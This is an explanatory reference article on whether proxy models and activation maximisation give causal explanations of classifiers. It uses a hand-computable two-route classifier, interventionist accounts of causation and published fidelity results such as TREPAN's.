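# Proxy models and activation maximisation as explanations of classifiers, and their causal limits

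## Classifiers and two ways of explaining them

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each of several classes. The input might be a photograph and the classes kinds of animal, or a loan application and the classes "repays" and "defaults". Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and no one can follow the arithmetic that turns a photograph into a set of probabilities. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining such classifiers after training. One is to build a proxy model, which imitates the classifier but is simple enough to understand. Another is activation maximisation, which searches for the input that maximises the probability of a class. Both face the objection that they do not show what in a given input caused the classifier to respond as it did.

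### What a classifier computes

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. A unit is either one neuron, which holds one of these results, or one channel, which is the same detector repeated across the image. The class outputs are also units. According to *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, early layers in trained image networks tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and later layers to more abstract patterns.

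The last layer holds one number for each class, the class score or logit. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score j) over all classes j

Suppose the scores for dog, cat and car are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change to the image lowers the cat score to −1 and leaves the other scores alone, the probability of dog rises to 0.84 even though the dog score has not changed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues, warns that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the alternatives unlikely. An explanation of a class's probability can therefore differ from an explanation of its score.

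A classifier's response is the output it gives to a particular input. When someone asks why the classifier labelled a photograph a dog, they want that response explained.

### Why a classifier with known weights can still be a black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" in two senses. A function may be proprietary, so that outsiders can send it inputs and see its outputs but can't inspect the formula. Even a credit-scoring formula that fits on one page can be a black box to the applicant in this sense. A function may also be too complicated for any human to understand, as a neural network can be even for the engineers who trained it and have all its weights.

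The second case is more puzzling, and *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) shows why with an example. An imaginary researcher, Laura, predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. Her first model is a straight line with two interpretable parameters: 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 is the expected gain in mathematics for each extra mark in Portuguese. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available attributes of the pupils, and the mean squared error on fresh data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that improvement must come from the extra attributes rather than the network itself. The network's weights can't be interpreted on their own, because a large value for one weight might raise the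 predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights.

Single units are not much easier to interpret. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies. So anyone with the weights can reproduce a response exactly by running the network, and still lack an explanation of it that a person could use.

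Rudin concludes that black-box models should not be used for high-stakes decisions. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, and she reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. When a readable model is as accurate as a black box, no separate explanation is needed. The choice is harder for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where deep networks have brought large gains, although Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible there too.

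### Four requests

"Explain the classifier" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from answering one request with material that belongs to another.

An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know why their particular data led to that decision. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) reserves the word "explanation" for the features of a given example that contributed to the decision. European law gives such requests some backing. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a dispute over Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company that had failed to give a customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but telling the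 customer how far different personal data would have changed the result may well be.

A regulator, or an engineer deciding whether to release a system, usually cares less about one applicant than about how the classifier behaves in general, including which features matter across the whole population and in which direction. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish the problem of finding a readable model that mimics the entire black box from that of giving reasons for its outcome on a single record.

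People who study the insides of networks ask what a single unit detects. The unit might be a channel in a middle layer or the output for "boat". *Feature Visualization* distinguishes this question from attribution, which scores each part of one input by its contribution to the response. A good description of what a unit detects need not refer to any particular photograph.

Scientists often want to learn about the world that the classifier models. Laura, for instance, cares about pupils and only incidentally about her network. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast her with an auditor. The auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal norms, while the scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. They argue that some methods can recover associations in the data from a good enough model, with error bars. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the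 Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, are more pessimistic. A check of reliability compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and a check of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so a perfect result on both would still leave the mechanism unknown. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues claim only that the methods recover associations, unless the scientist adds further assumptions, while Oh and Jin are concerned with causes and mechanisms. A lender could therefore have a correct explanation of why a classifier rejected an application and still not know why people default.

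*Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) cites a different division of the field, into learned representations, individual predictions, model behaviour and representative examples. The first three correspond to the questions of what a unit detects, why one input got its response and how the classifier behaves in general. The fourth is a form of answer rather than a question, and none of the four covers the world outside the model.

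### Proxy models and activation maximisation

A proxy model, also called a surrogate model, is a simpler model trained to imitate a classifier's outputs, including its mistakes, so that people can interpret it in place of the classifier. It may be a short decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum of features. Its success is measured by fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which a very simple proxy misses much of what a complicated classifier does, while a detailed one is hard to read. One way to ease this trade-off is to fit the proxy to only a small region of inputs. Researchers have used proxies of the whole classifier to describe its general behaviour, and proxies fitted around one input to explain a single output.

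Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a class probability, or the activity of an internal unit, as large as possible, without building a second model of the classifier. The result is called a maximising input or, when it is an image, a feature visualisation. On an image network, an unrestricted search tends to produce meaningless noise that strongly activates the network, so practitioners add a regulariser, a term or constraint that makes the result look natural or keeps it simple. The method is meant to show what a unit detects, and the unit is most often the class output. *Feature Visualization* credits the core idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and researchers still build on it. *UNBOX* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to search for verbal descriptions that strongly activate a class. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities,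 so it works on systems whose weights are secret.

An explanation can be global, covering the whole classifier, or local, covering a single response. Proxies can be either, though Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer to think of a continuous scale, from a region containing every possible input down to a tiny neighbourhood of one. Activation maximisation is at the global end. *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs* (2022), which applies it to classifiers of three-dimensional scans, describes the result as an ideal input for a particular class and concedes that a global explanation may not be precise for each case. Montavon and colleagues distinguish finding a good prototype of a class from identifying which features make a given input representative of it, and they use other methods for the latter. Neither proxies nor maximising inputs were designed to establish what is true of the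 world.

### The two-route classifier

On a real network it is hard to tell whether an explanation has the causes right, because no one has the correct answer to compare it with. A classifier small enough to work out by hand avoids the problem. The two-route classifier has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It computes

p = max(x1, 0.9·x2)

as the probability of a class, and it assigns the class when p is at least 0.5. For a concrete picture, let the class be "boat", let x1 be how clearly a photograph shows a hull, and let x2 be how clearly it shows a sail. A strong enough hull will do, and so will a strong enough sail, although the sail counts for slightly less. "Removing" a feature means setting it to 0 and leaving the other feature alone.

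Input A is (0.1, 0.8), a faint hull and a clear sail. Input B is (0.6, 0.6), with both moderately clear. The true values are these:

| | Input A: (0.1, 0.8) | Input B: (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | p = 0.72, class assigned | p = 0.60, class assigned |
| x1 removed | p = 0.72, class assigned | p = 0.54, class assigned |
| x2 removed | p = 0.10, class lost | p = 0.60, class assigned |
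| Both removed | p = 0, class lost | p = 0, class lost |

At A, the classification depends on x2. Removing x2 lowers the probability to 0.1, so the classifier no longer assigns the class. Removing x1 has no effect, and raising it would have none until it passed 0.72.

At B, removing x1 lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.54, which is still above the threshold, so the class does not change. Removing x2 does not change the probability. Someone who tried only these two removals might conclude that neither feature matters much to the class. But removing both takes p to 0, because either feature is enough to keep the class when the other is removed. The explanation also depends on whether one is explaining the probability or the class, since x1 sets the probability at exactly 0.60 but is not needed for the class.

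The objection to both methods is that they can look convincing while being wrong about what caused the response at A or B. The crude proxy "p = x1" returns 0.6 at B, as the classifier does, so its fidelity on that input is perfect. But it predicts that removing x1 would lower the probability to 0, when the true value is 0.54. Activation maximisation produces a photograph with a perfectly clear hull, because only x1 = 1 gives the highest possible probability of 1, while x2 alone can give no more than 0.9. That photograph shows something true about the classifier, but it is a poor guide to A, where the hull contributed nothing.

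Rudin describes the same problem in a setting with more at stake, the prediction of rearrest. Most classifiers that predict rearrest use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has examined, so a proxy could match the predictions fairly well with a rule that cites race. A defendant who read that rule would learn something false about how the classifier computed the score. Rudin prefers to call such proxies "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) make the broader criticism that no existing tool for explaining image classifiers started from a formal definition of cause. Such a broad claim calls for some caution because they were introducing a rival tool that does.

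A defender of global proxies and maximising inputs can argue that they were never meant to explain a single response, and that anyone who reads them that way is making a mistake. This defence does not apply to proxies fitted around a single input, because they were designed to explain a single response.

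## What makes an explanation causal

Whether an explanation shows what caused a response depends on what counts as a cause. Of the accounts philosophers have given, interventionism fits classifiers best. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed related forms of it, in which a cause is something whose change would change the effect. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this idea to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Researchers can learn what a part of a system contributes to its behaviour by altering that part and observing what happens.

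### Causes and interventions

The change has to be an intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value, cuts that variable off from whatever normally determines it, and leaves everything else alone except what the variable itself affects. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish setting X to x from merely observing that X is x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather, so the reading predicts storms well, but moving the needle by hand won't cause one.

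Woodward adds that an intervention must not reach the effect by some other route. Suppose patients recover faster because a doctor has given them a pill, although the drug in the pill does nothing. The recovery follows the doctor's action, but the drug did not cause it. When an intervention is clean in this sense, and the system always gives the same output for the same input, the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x is a simple difference, with all other causes held at their background values:

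effect = (Y under do(X = x)) − (Y under do(X = x′))

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) repeats two standard arguments from philosophy for why an explanation should track causes. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way round, even though one can calculate either from the other. Similarly, the fact that nobody watered a rock does not explain why it is not alive. Correlation and logical deduction do not separate good explanations from bad ones in these cases, but asking what would change under an intervention does.

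Classifiers suit this account unusually well because anyone can enter an input, change one number and enter it again. Medical researchers have to compare groups, since they can't observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. At input A of the two-route classifier, do(x2 = 0) lowers the response from 0.72 to 0.10, so the effect of the sail is exactly 0.62. Measuring this effect does not require the weights. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, attribute a model's output to its inputs using only its observed responses, and they argue that their approach can in principle work on any black box.

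The things people want to talk about, such as hulls and sails, are harder to intervene on because a real image classifier receives only pixels. Sani and colleagues point out that a single pixel may contribute very little even when many pixels together matter a great deal. To remove a sail from a photograph, someone has to change many pixels at once and decide what to put in their place.

### Three conditions for causal grounding

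White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, apply Woodward's account to single predictions. They think a satisfactory explanation needs both an equation, at least approximately true, that relates the response to the input features, and examples of changed inputs that the equation supports. To show why the examples alone are not enough, they imagine a bank that turns down Mr Jones's loan application and tells him that an income of $35,000 instead of $32,000 would have changed the decision. Even if that is true, he still doesn't know whether the classifier would reject him at any income below $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA.

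Requiring an equation would rule out most maximising inputs from the start, so a looser standard is more useful for comparing them with proxies. An explanation has causal grounding if it meets three conditions:

1. It is about this classifier, the function that produced the response.
2. It is about this input.
3. It is right about how the response would change under interventions on this input.

This definition is a synthesis made for this reference, and none of the writers discussed here states it in this form. The three conditions could be combined into a single requirement that an explanation correctly imply how this classifier would have responded if this input had been different. Separating them is useful because proxies and maximising inputs tend to fail different conditions.

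With a proxy for the whole classifier, a reader may mistake how the proxy works for how the classifier works, and may also miss what happened in a particular case. A proxy fitted around one input concerns the right case, but it is still a substitute function, and the main risk is that it wrongly predicts what would happen if the input changed. Activation maximisation uses the classifier itself, but it produces a new input and does not show how changing the original input would have changed the response.

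Explanations can be right about interventions to different degrees and over different ranges. At input A, each extra 0.1 of sail adds 0.09 to the probability, but only while x2 is above about 0.11. Below that, the faint hull determines the probability, which stays at 0.10. On Woodward's account, a generalisation can explain a case even if it holds only within a limited domain. Some inaccuracy is tolerable too. In an example from White and d'Avila Garcez, a neural network put the probability that a person earned more than $50,000 at 0.26. Their local equation predicted 0.61 if the person were married, and the network gave 0.57. That error of 0.04 hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether marriage made a large difference, but it could matter a lot to someone near a decision threshold.

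The answer also depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. At input B, removing the sail leaves the probability at 0.60, but raising x2 to 1 lifts it to 0.90. So the sail is relevant to why the probability was 0.60 rather than higher, but not to why it was 0.60 rather than lower. Woodward holds that explaining an outcome always means explaining why it occurred rather than some alternative.

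### Features that replace each other and features that need each other

Input B is a harder case when we want to explain the class. Under the but-for test, which is standard in law, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. At B, removing either feature alone leaves the class unchanged, so by this test neither feature caused the classification, even though removing both changes the class.

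Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest fire with the same structure. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. He writes the fire as max(L, MD), where L is 1 if lightning struck, MD is 1 if the match was dropped, and each is 0 otherwise. The definition of actual causation that he and Pearl proposed in 2001 handles this case by allowing changes to other variables before the but-for test is applied. Without the lightning, the match would have made the difference, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause for the same reason. At B, the hull makes the difference between 0.60 and 0 when the sail is removed, and the sail makes the difference between 0.54 and 0 when the hull is removed, so both are causes.

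A further clause prevents everything from counting as a cause by requiring that the supposed cause still produce the outcome after the other changes. The hull at input A fails this requirement because, with the sail removed, a hull of 0.1 is far too faint to keep the class unchanged.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this rule, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire, and each is only part of a cause. Chockler and colleagues treat a part of a cause as a cause, which makes the versions agree about B. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful.

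Identifying both features as causes doesn't show how close each came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a degree of responsibility. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the feature, and it is 0 for anything that is not a cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive and has responsibility 1. At B one other change is enough, so the hull and the sail each have responsibility 1/2. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this measure qualitatively agrees with how people allocate responsibility. However, it counts changes and ignores their size, so it gives the hull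 and the sail equal responsibility even though only the hull sets the probability at 0.60.

Some features act only jointly. Halpern's other version of the fire needs both the lightning and the match, and he writes it as min(L, MD). A classifier with p = min(x1, x2) works in the same way. At (0.8, 0.8) its probability is 0.8, and removing either feature takes it to 0. Each feature passes the but-for test and has responsibility 1. The three cases compare as follows, with the class assigned at 0.5 or above:

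| | Fall in p without x1 | Fall in p without x2 | Fall in p without both | Responsibility for the class (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, p = max(x1, 0.9·x2) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0, 1 |
| Input B, p = max(x1, 0.9·x2) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.60 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (0.8, 0.8), p = min(x1, x2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1, 1 |

At B the two separate falls add up to 0.06, a tenth of the features' combined effect. In the joint case they add up to 1.6, twice the whole probability. An attribution that divides the total response among the features can't report all of these effects correctly. If it splits the 0.8 into two equal shares, a reader will expect removing the hull to leave 0.4, but it leaves 0. To predict the effects of interventions correctly in such cases, an explanation has to cover combinations of features.

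*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines an explanation, roughly, as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the outcome across a stated range of situations and includes part of an actual cause. At B, the hull alone qualifies and so does the sail alone, so the response has two complete explanations. In the joint case, only the hull and sail together qualify.

Which events count as causes can also depend on which variables we include. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we record only who threw, the case looks exactly like the forest fire, but most people say that Suzy alone broke the bottle. Halpern gets this answer by adding variables for whose rock hit. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. We can do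 the same at B by adding variables for which route supplied the maximum. The hull's route did, with 0.60 against the sail's 0.54. If we hold fixed that the sail's route did not, removing the hull loses the class, so the hull becomes the only cause. Someone who can see inside a classifier may therefore reach a different verdict from someone who can only query it as a black box, without either being mistaken.

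### Interventions that produce strange inputs

A common way to remove a sail from a photograph is to put a grey square over it. If the classifier never saw grey squares in training, the result is an off-distribution input. If the probability of "boat" then falls, the cause may be the missing sail or the grey square.

A pill can work as a placebo, by a route other than its drug, and masking part of an image can raise the same problem. Painting a region grey is a clean intervention on its pixels, and the new response is a fact about the classifier. But it may not be a clean intervention on the sail shown there, because the grey square may affect the response by a route that has nothing to do with sails. Many disputes about masking come from confusing these two claims.

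Chockler and colleagues argue that masked images are legitimate inputs because real objects often block one another, and covering a cat's ear does not alter the pixels that show its eye. I think this is a good argument for treating pixels as independent, as their method requires. However, it does not establish that a classifier treats a grey square only as missing information. Chockler and colleagues accept that independence fails for tabular data such as loan records, where changing one entry and keeping the others can describe a person who could not exist.

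Philosophers have met the same difficulty elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intervention that simply sets a variable to a value from one that must also be possible in some stated sense. Simple setting is enough for studying what a classifier computes, because the function has a value for every input it accepts. Halpern and Pearl also considered a version of their definition that admits only "allowable" settings, so that an unreasonable scenario can't turn something into a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) went further and combined the theory of causality with a theory of what is normal. None of this work establishes which edited photographs are normal enough. An explanation should therefore state what replaced the removed feature, since a blurred patch and a grey one may lead to different results.

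### Causes of the response and causes in the world

Suppose a classifier forecasts storms from a barometer reading. The reading causes the forecast, since setting it to a different value changes the forecast, but it does not cause the storm. An explanation that cites the reading is therefore correct about the classifier, though it would be wrong as an explanation of the weather. Causal grounding concerns only the classifier, so a feature can cause a response without causing anything outside the classifier.

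White and d'Avila Garcez note that when a person acts to change one feature, others that depend on it may change too. A customer who takes a better-paid job to improve her chances of a loan may also shorten her time with her current employer, and the bank's classifier may use both features. An explanation could be right about how a higher income alone would change the classifier's response and still be poor advice.

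Causes in the world also matter when an explanation uses features that are not the classifier's own inputs. Sani and colleagues want to explain chest X-ray classifications using features that a radiologist has marked on each image, such as effusion, a build-up of fluid. These features tend to occur together for medical reasons, so one may correlate with the prediction without affecting it. Their method applies a causal discovery algorithm to the annotations and predictions. The algorithm tests which associations remain after accounting for other features, and tries to separate features that cause the prediction from those that only share a hidden cause with it. The results depend on assumptions about how causal relationships affect statistical associations, and Sani and colleagues acknowledge that simulating interventions directly, where possible, may be more informative.

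### General claims and single cases

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about one case, the kind Halpern's definitions are for. Sani and colleagues choose the general kind and ask which features make a difference to a classifier's predictions overall.

A true causal claim about a classifier's average behaviour can mislead about its response to a particular input. If every combination of hull and sail is equally common, removing the hull from the two-route classifier's inputs lowers the probability by 0.185 on average, and removing the sail lowers it by 0.135. The hull matters more on average, but only the sail matters at input A, so using these averages to explain the response at A would put the two features in the wrong order of importance.

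### Does the explanation depend on the response?

So far the question has been whether the explanation correctly identifies the causes of the response. One can also ask whether the response influences the explanation. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) studies this by examining factors that affect both.

Karimi and colleagues varied hyperparameters, the choices an engineer makes before training, such as the learning rate, the activation function and the method of setting the initial weights. Changing these choices produces different trained networks, which may respond differently to the same image and yield different explanations. Training enough networks would have taken a great deal of computation, so they used an existing collection of 30,000 small networks for each of four image datasets. The hyperparameters in the collection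 were drawn at random, so comparing the networks resembles an experiment.

They tested four saliency methods, which map the pixels that matter most to a response: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. For each image, they measured how much changing a hyperparameter altered the response and how much it altered the map, then correlated the two effects. Their benchmark was an "explanation" that just copies the response, which gives a perfect correlation.

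None of the four methods came close to the benchmark. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation rose with network accuracy but remained moderate. The paper reports a drop among the most accurate 1% on one dataset, so the trend among the most accurate networks is unclear. Karimi and colleagues then shuffled the responses and recomputed the maps to estimate how much of the hyperparameters' influence bypassed the response. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of it bypassed the response. The gap from the benchmark also widened as accuracy increased, which worried them because people are likely to use accurate networks.

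These results are a reason for caution about saliency maps, but they have limits. The networks had only 4,970 parameters each, and on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, even the top 1% were right only 50 to 57% of the time. Karimi and colleagues say that the shuffling only approximates a proper analysis of the two paths. The benchmark is also questionable, because a good explanation should sometimes change when the response does not. For example, the crude proxy p = x1 matches the two-route classifier's response at input B, but a correct explanation of one would be wrong for the other.

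They also did not test proxies or activation maximisation, and they leave proxies to future work. For activation maximisation, part of the answer follows from the method. The search never uses the photograph whose response someone wants explained, so the maximising input for "boat" is the same for photograph A and photograph B.

### Explanations with other aims

Causal accuracy is arguably only one thing to want from an explanation. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that an equation faithful enough for a data scientist may be useless to a bank customer, who may only want to know which features mattered most. Karimi and colleagues say that their measure neither implies nor follows from intelligibility or user-friendliness. Their benchmark shows this, since a copy of the response depends perfectly on the response but explains nothing.

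The objection is right that many uses don't require causal knowledge. An engineer may get a good hypothesis from a maximising input, and a regulator may find a rough summary of a lender's decisions helpful, without knowing what caused any particular response. But some aims that don't sound causal still require this knowledge. A customer who asks which features counted most will be misled if the features named made no difference to her case. The Court of Justice has suggested that companies tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which requires facts about interventions.

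## Proxy models of the whole classifier

Anyone who can query a classifier can build a global proxy for it, without access to its weights or knowledge of what kind of model it is. A proxy built this way is based only on comparing inputs with outputs, which is the starting point for the causal objection.

### Building a proxy and measuring its fidelity

The procedure has four steps:

1. Gather a set of inputs, often the classifier's own training data.
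2. Run the classifier on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum of a few features, with the recorded outputs as labels in place of the true answers.
4. Compare the outputs of the proxy and the classifier on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

The code for a proxy model can be very short. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), the user trains a neural network, collects its predicted labels and fits a decision tree of at most three levels to those labels.

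Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as a search among simple models for the one that minimises

mismatch with the classifier + λ × complexity of the proxy

Complexity might be the number of leaves on a tree, and λ sets how much mismatch the builder will accept for a simpler one.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the percentage of inputs on which the proxy and the classifier assign the same class. Suppose every combination of hull and sail is equally common. The two-route classifier assigns "boat" when x1 is at least 0.5 or x2 is at least about 0.56. A tree with the single test "x1 ≥ 0.5" agrees with it on 78% of inputs, but a proxy that always returned "boat" would agree on 72%. Adding a test of x2 to the tree brings fidelity to 100%.

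For probabilities, a common measure is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the proxy reproduces. On the same inputs, the best weighted sum is p = 0.155 + 0.555·x1 + 0.405·x2, with an R² of 0.76. It gives 0.53 at input A, where the classifier gives 0.72, and 0.73 at input B, where the classifier gives 0.60. These errors arise because no weighted sum can behave like a maximum. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that a global proxy may smooth away distinct regimes, and recommends flagging the regions where the proxy is unreliable. In this example, the regimes are the inputs where the hull sets the probability and those where the sail does.

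All these measures compare outputs on unmodified inputs. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 sources that propose ways to evaluate explanations. They found 34 that compare a proxy's outputs with the classifier's, which they class as observing the model rather than intervening on its inputs. They found only one source for counterfactuability, their name for a measure of proxy fidelity that changes the inputs.

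### TREPAN and later methods

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an influential early method, in the mid-1990s. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as it works downwards, because each split divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and querying the network for their labels, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject only to the conditions already set on the path down the tree.

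TREPAN estimates the fraction of inputs that reach each node, multiplies it by the rate at which the tree and the network disagree there, and expands the node with the highest product. A split can test several conditions at once, requiring at least m of n to hold. One such split could express the two-route classifier's rule for assigning the class, which is that at least one of "x1 ≥ 0.5" and "x2 ≥ 0.56" holds.

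Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and tested them on four datasets. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, a standard program.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
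| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every dataset, though the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter data. The fidelity figures are harder to judge. On the promoter data, the trees agreed with the network on 85.7% of cases, which is less often than they matched the true labels. In a yes-or-no task, two models with the same accuracies as the trees and the network but unrelated errors would agree on about 81% of cases, so the observed agreement is not far above what accuracy alone would produce.

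Vidal and Ferry link TREPAN to later work on distillation, in which a smaller or simpler model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They cite Hinton and colleagues (2015) and Frosst and Hinton, who distilled a neural network into a tree. Decision trees are still "widely used" as global proxies, according to *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025). Most practical programs build them one split at a time, because finding the best possible tree is computationally hard, but newer exact algorithms can find it for some problems. Vidal and Ferry note that these algorithms would also produce optimal proxies if given the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels.

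Language models can now write proxies too. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a tool that returned only a medical model's predictions. The language model audited 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and its proxies reached a mean R² of 0.976. A human analyst's simpler formula reached 0.959. But the language model's proxies had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, and probably no one could take in a formula that long.

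### The argument from equal outputs

High fidelity invites the inference that the classifier works as the proxy does. The argument against that inference has three premises:

1. To explain a response is to say what in the input produced it.
2. A proxy's structure shows what produces the proxy's output.
3. Two functions can return equal outputs on a set of inputs and yet depend on those inputs in different ways.

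Rudin points out that an explanation model can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. A proxy's fidelity therefore does not, on its own, show what produced the classifier's response.

The two-route classifier shows how this happens. Suppose the hull and the sail are equally clear in every available photograph, so x1 always equals x2. The classifier's output is then x1, and the proxies "p = x1" and "p = x2" both have perfect fidelity. This data includes input B but not input A.

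| | Classifier | Proxy "p = x1" | Proxy "p = x2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at B (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B with x1 removed | 0.54 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B with x2 removed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Response at A (0.1, 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

At B, both proxies give the correct output but opposite explanations of it. A reader of "p = x2" would think the sail was responsible for the whole 0.60, although removing the sail changes nothing.

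Mixing the two doesn't help. Any proxy of the form p = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2, with w between 0 and 1, also has perfect fidelity on this data. But w has to be 0.1 to predict the removal of the hull at B correctly, and 1 to predict the removal of the sail correctly, so each of these infinitely many proxies is wrong about at least one removal. Dembinsky and colleagues also suggest that several equivalent proxies may exist, and that this is why they found no measure that compares a proxy with a known correct one.

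Perfectly matched features are rare in practice, but real systems with similar outputs can still depend on different things. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each pair, they measured how well one model's confidence in its answer predicted the other's, and how well the effect of deleting a sentence from one model's prompt predicted the effect of the same deletion on the other. The median r² (the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.718 for confidence and 0.451 for the deletions.

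None of these models was trained to imitate another, so a purpose-built proxy might do better. The gap between the two figures is also hard to interpret, because models that get the answers right will agree with each other for that reason alone. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found an r² for confidence of 0.66 overall, but 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was true and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was false. Among questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap sometimes reversed. The low agreement about deletions is better evidence for the argument than the size of the gap.

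The trouble arguably lies in the data rather than the method. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so even if x1 equalled x2 in every photograph, it would generate inputs such as (0.1, 0.8), which would show that neither simple proxy fits. The choice of queries therefore matters as much as the fidelity score. But Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity only on real test examples, so their scores don't show how well the trees matched the networks on the made-up inputs. Many made-up combinations may also be off-distribution, and a small tree that uses its splits on them has fewer left for ordinary cases.

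The premise about a proxy's structure also needs qualifying, because people can misread even a small tree. For example, the tree that first tests whether x1 is at least 0.5 and, if not, whether x2 is at least 0.56 classifies input A as "boat" by the path "x1 below 0.5, x2 at least 0.56". A reader of that path might conclude that the faint hull helped, when the sail alone guarantees the class. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read off interpretable models can include any number of such redundant conditions. It proposes computing a sufficient set of conditions from which none can be dropped, which is fast for decision trees and rule lists.

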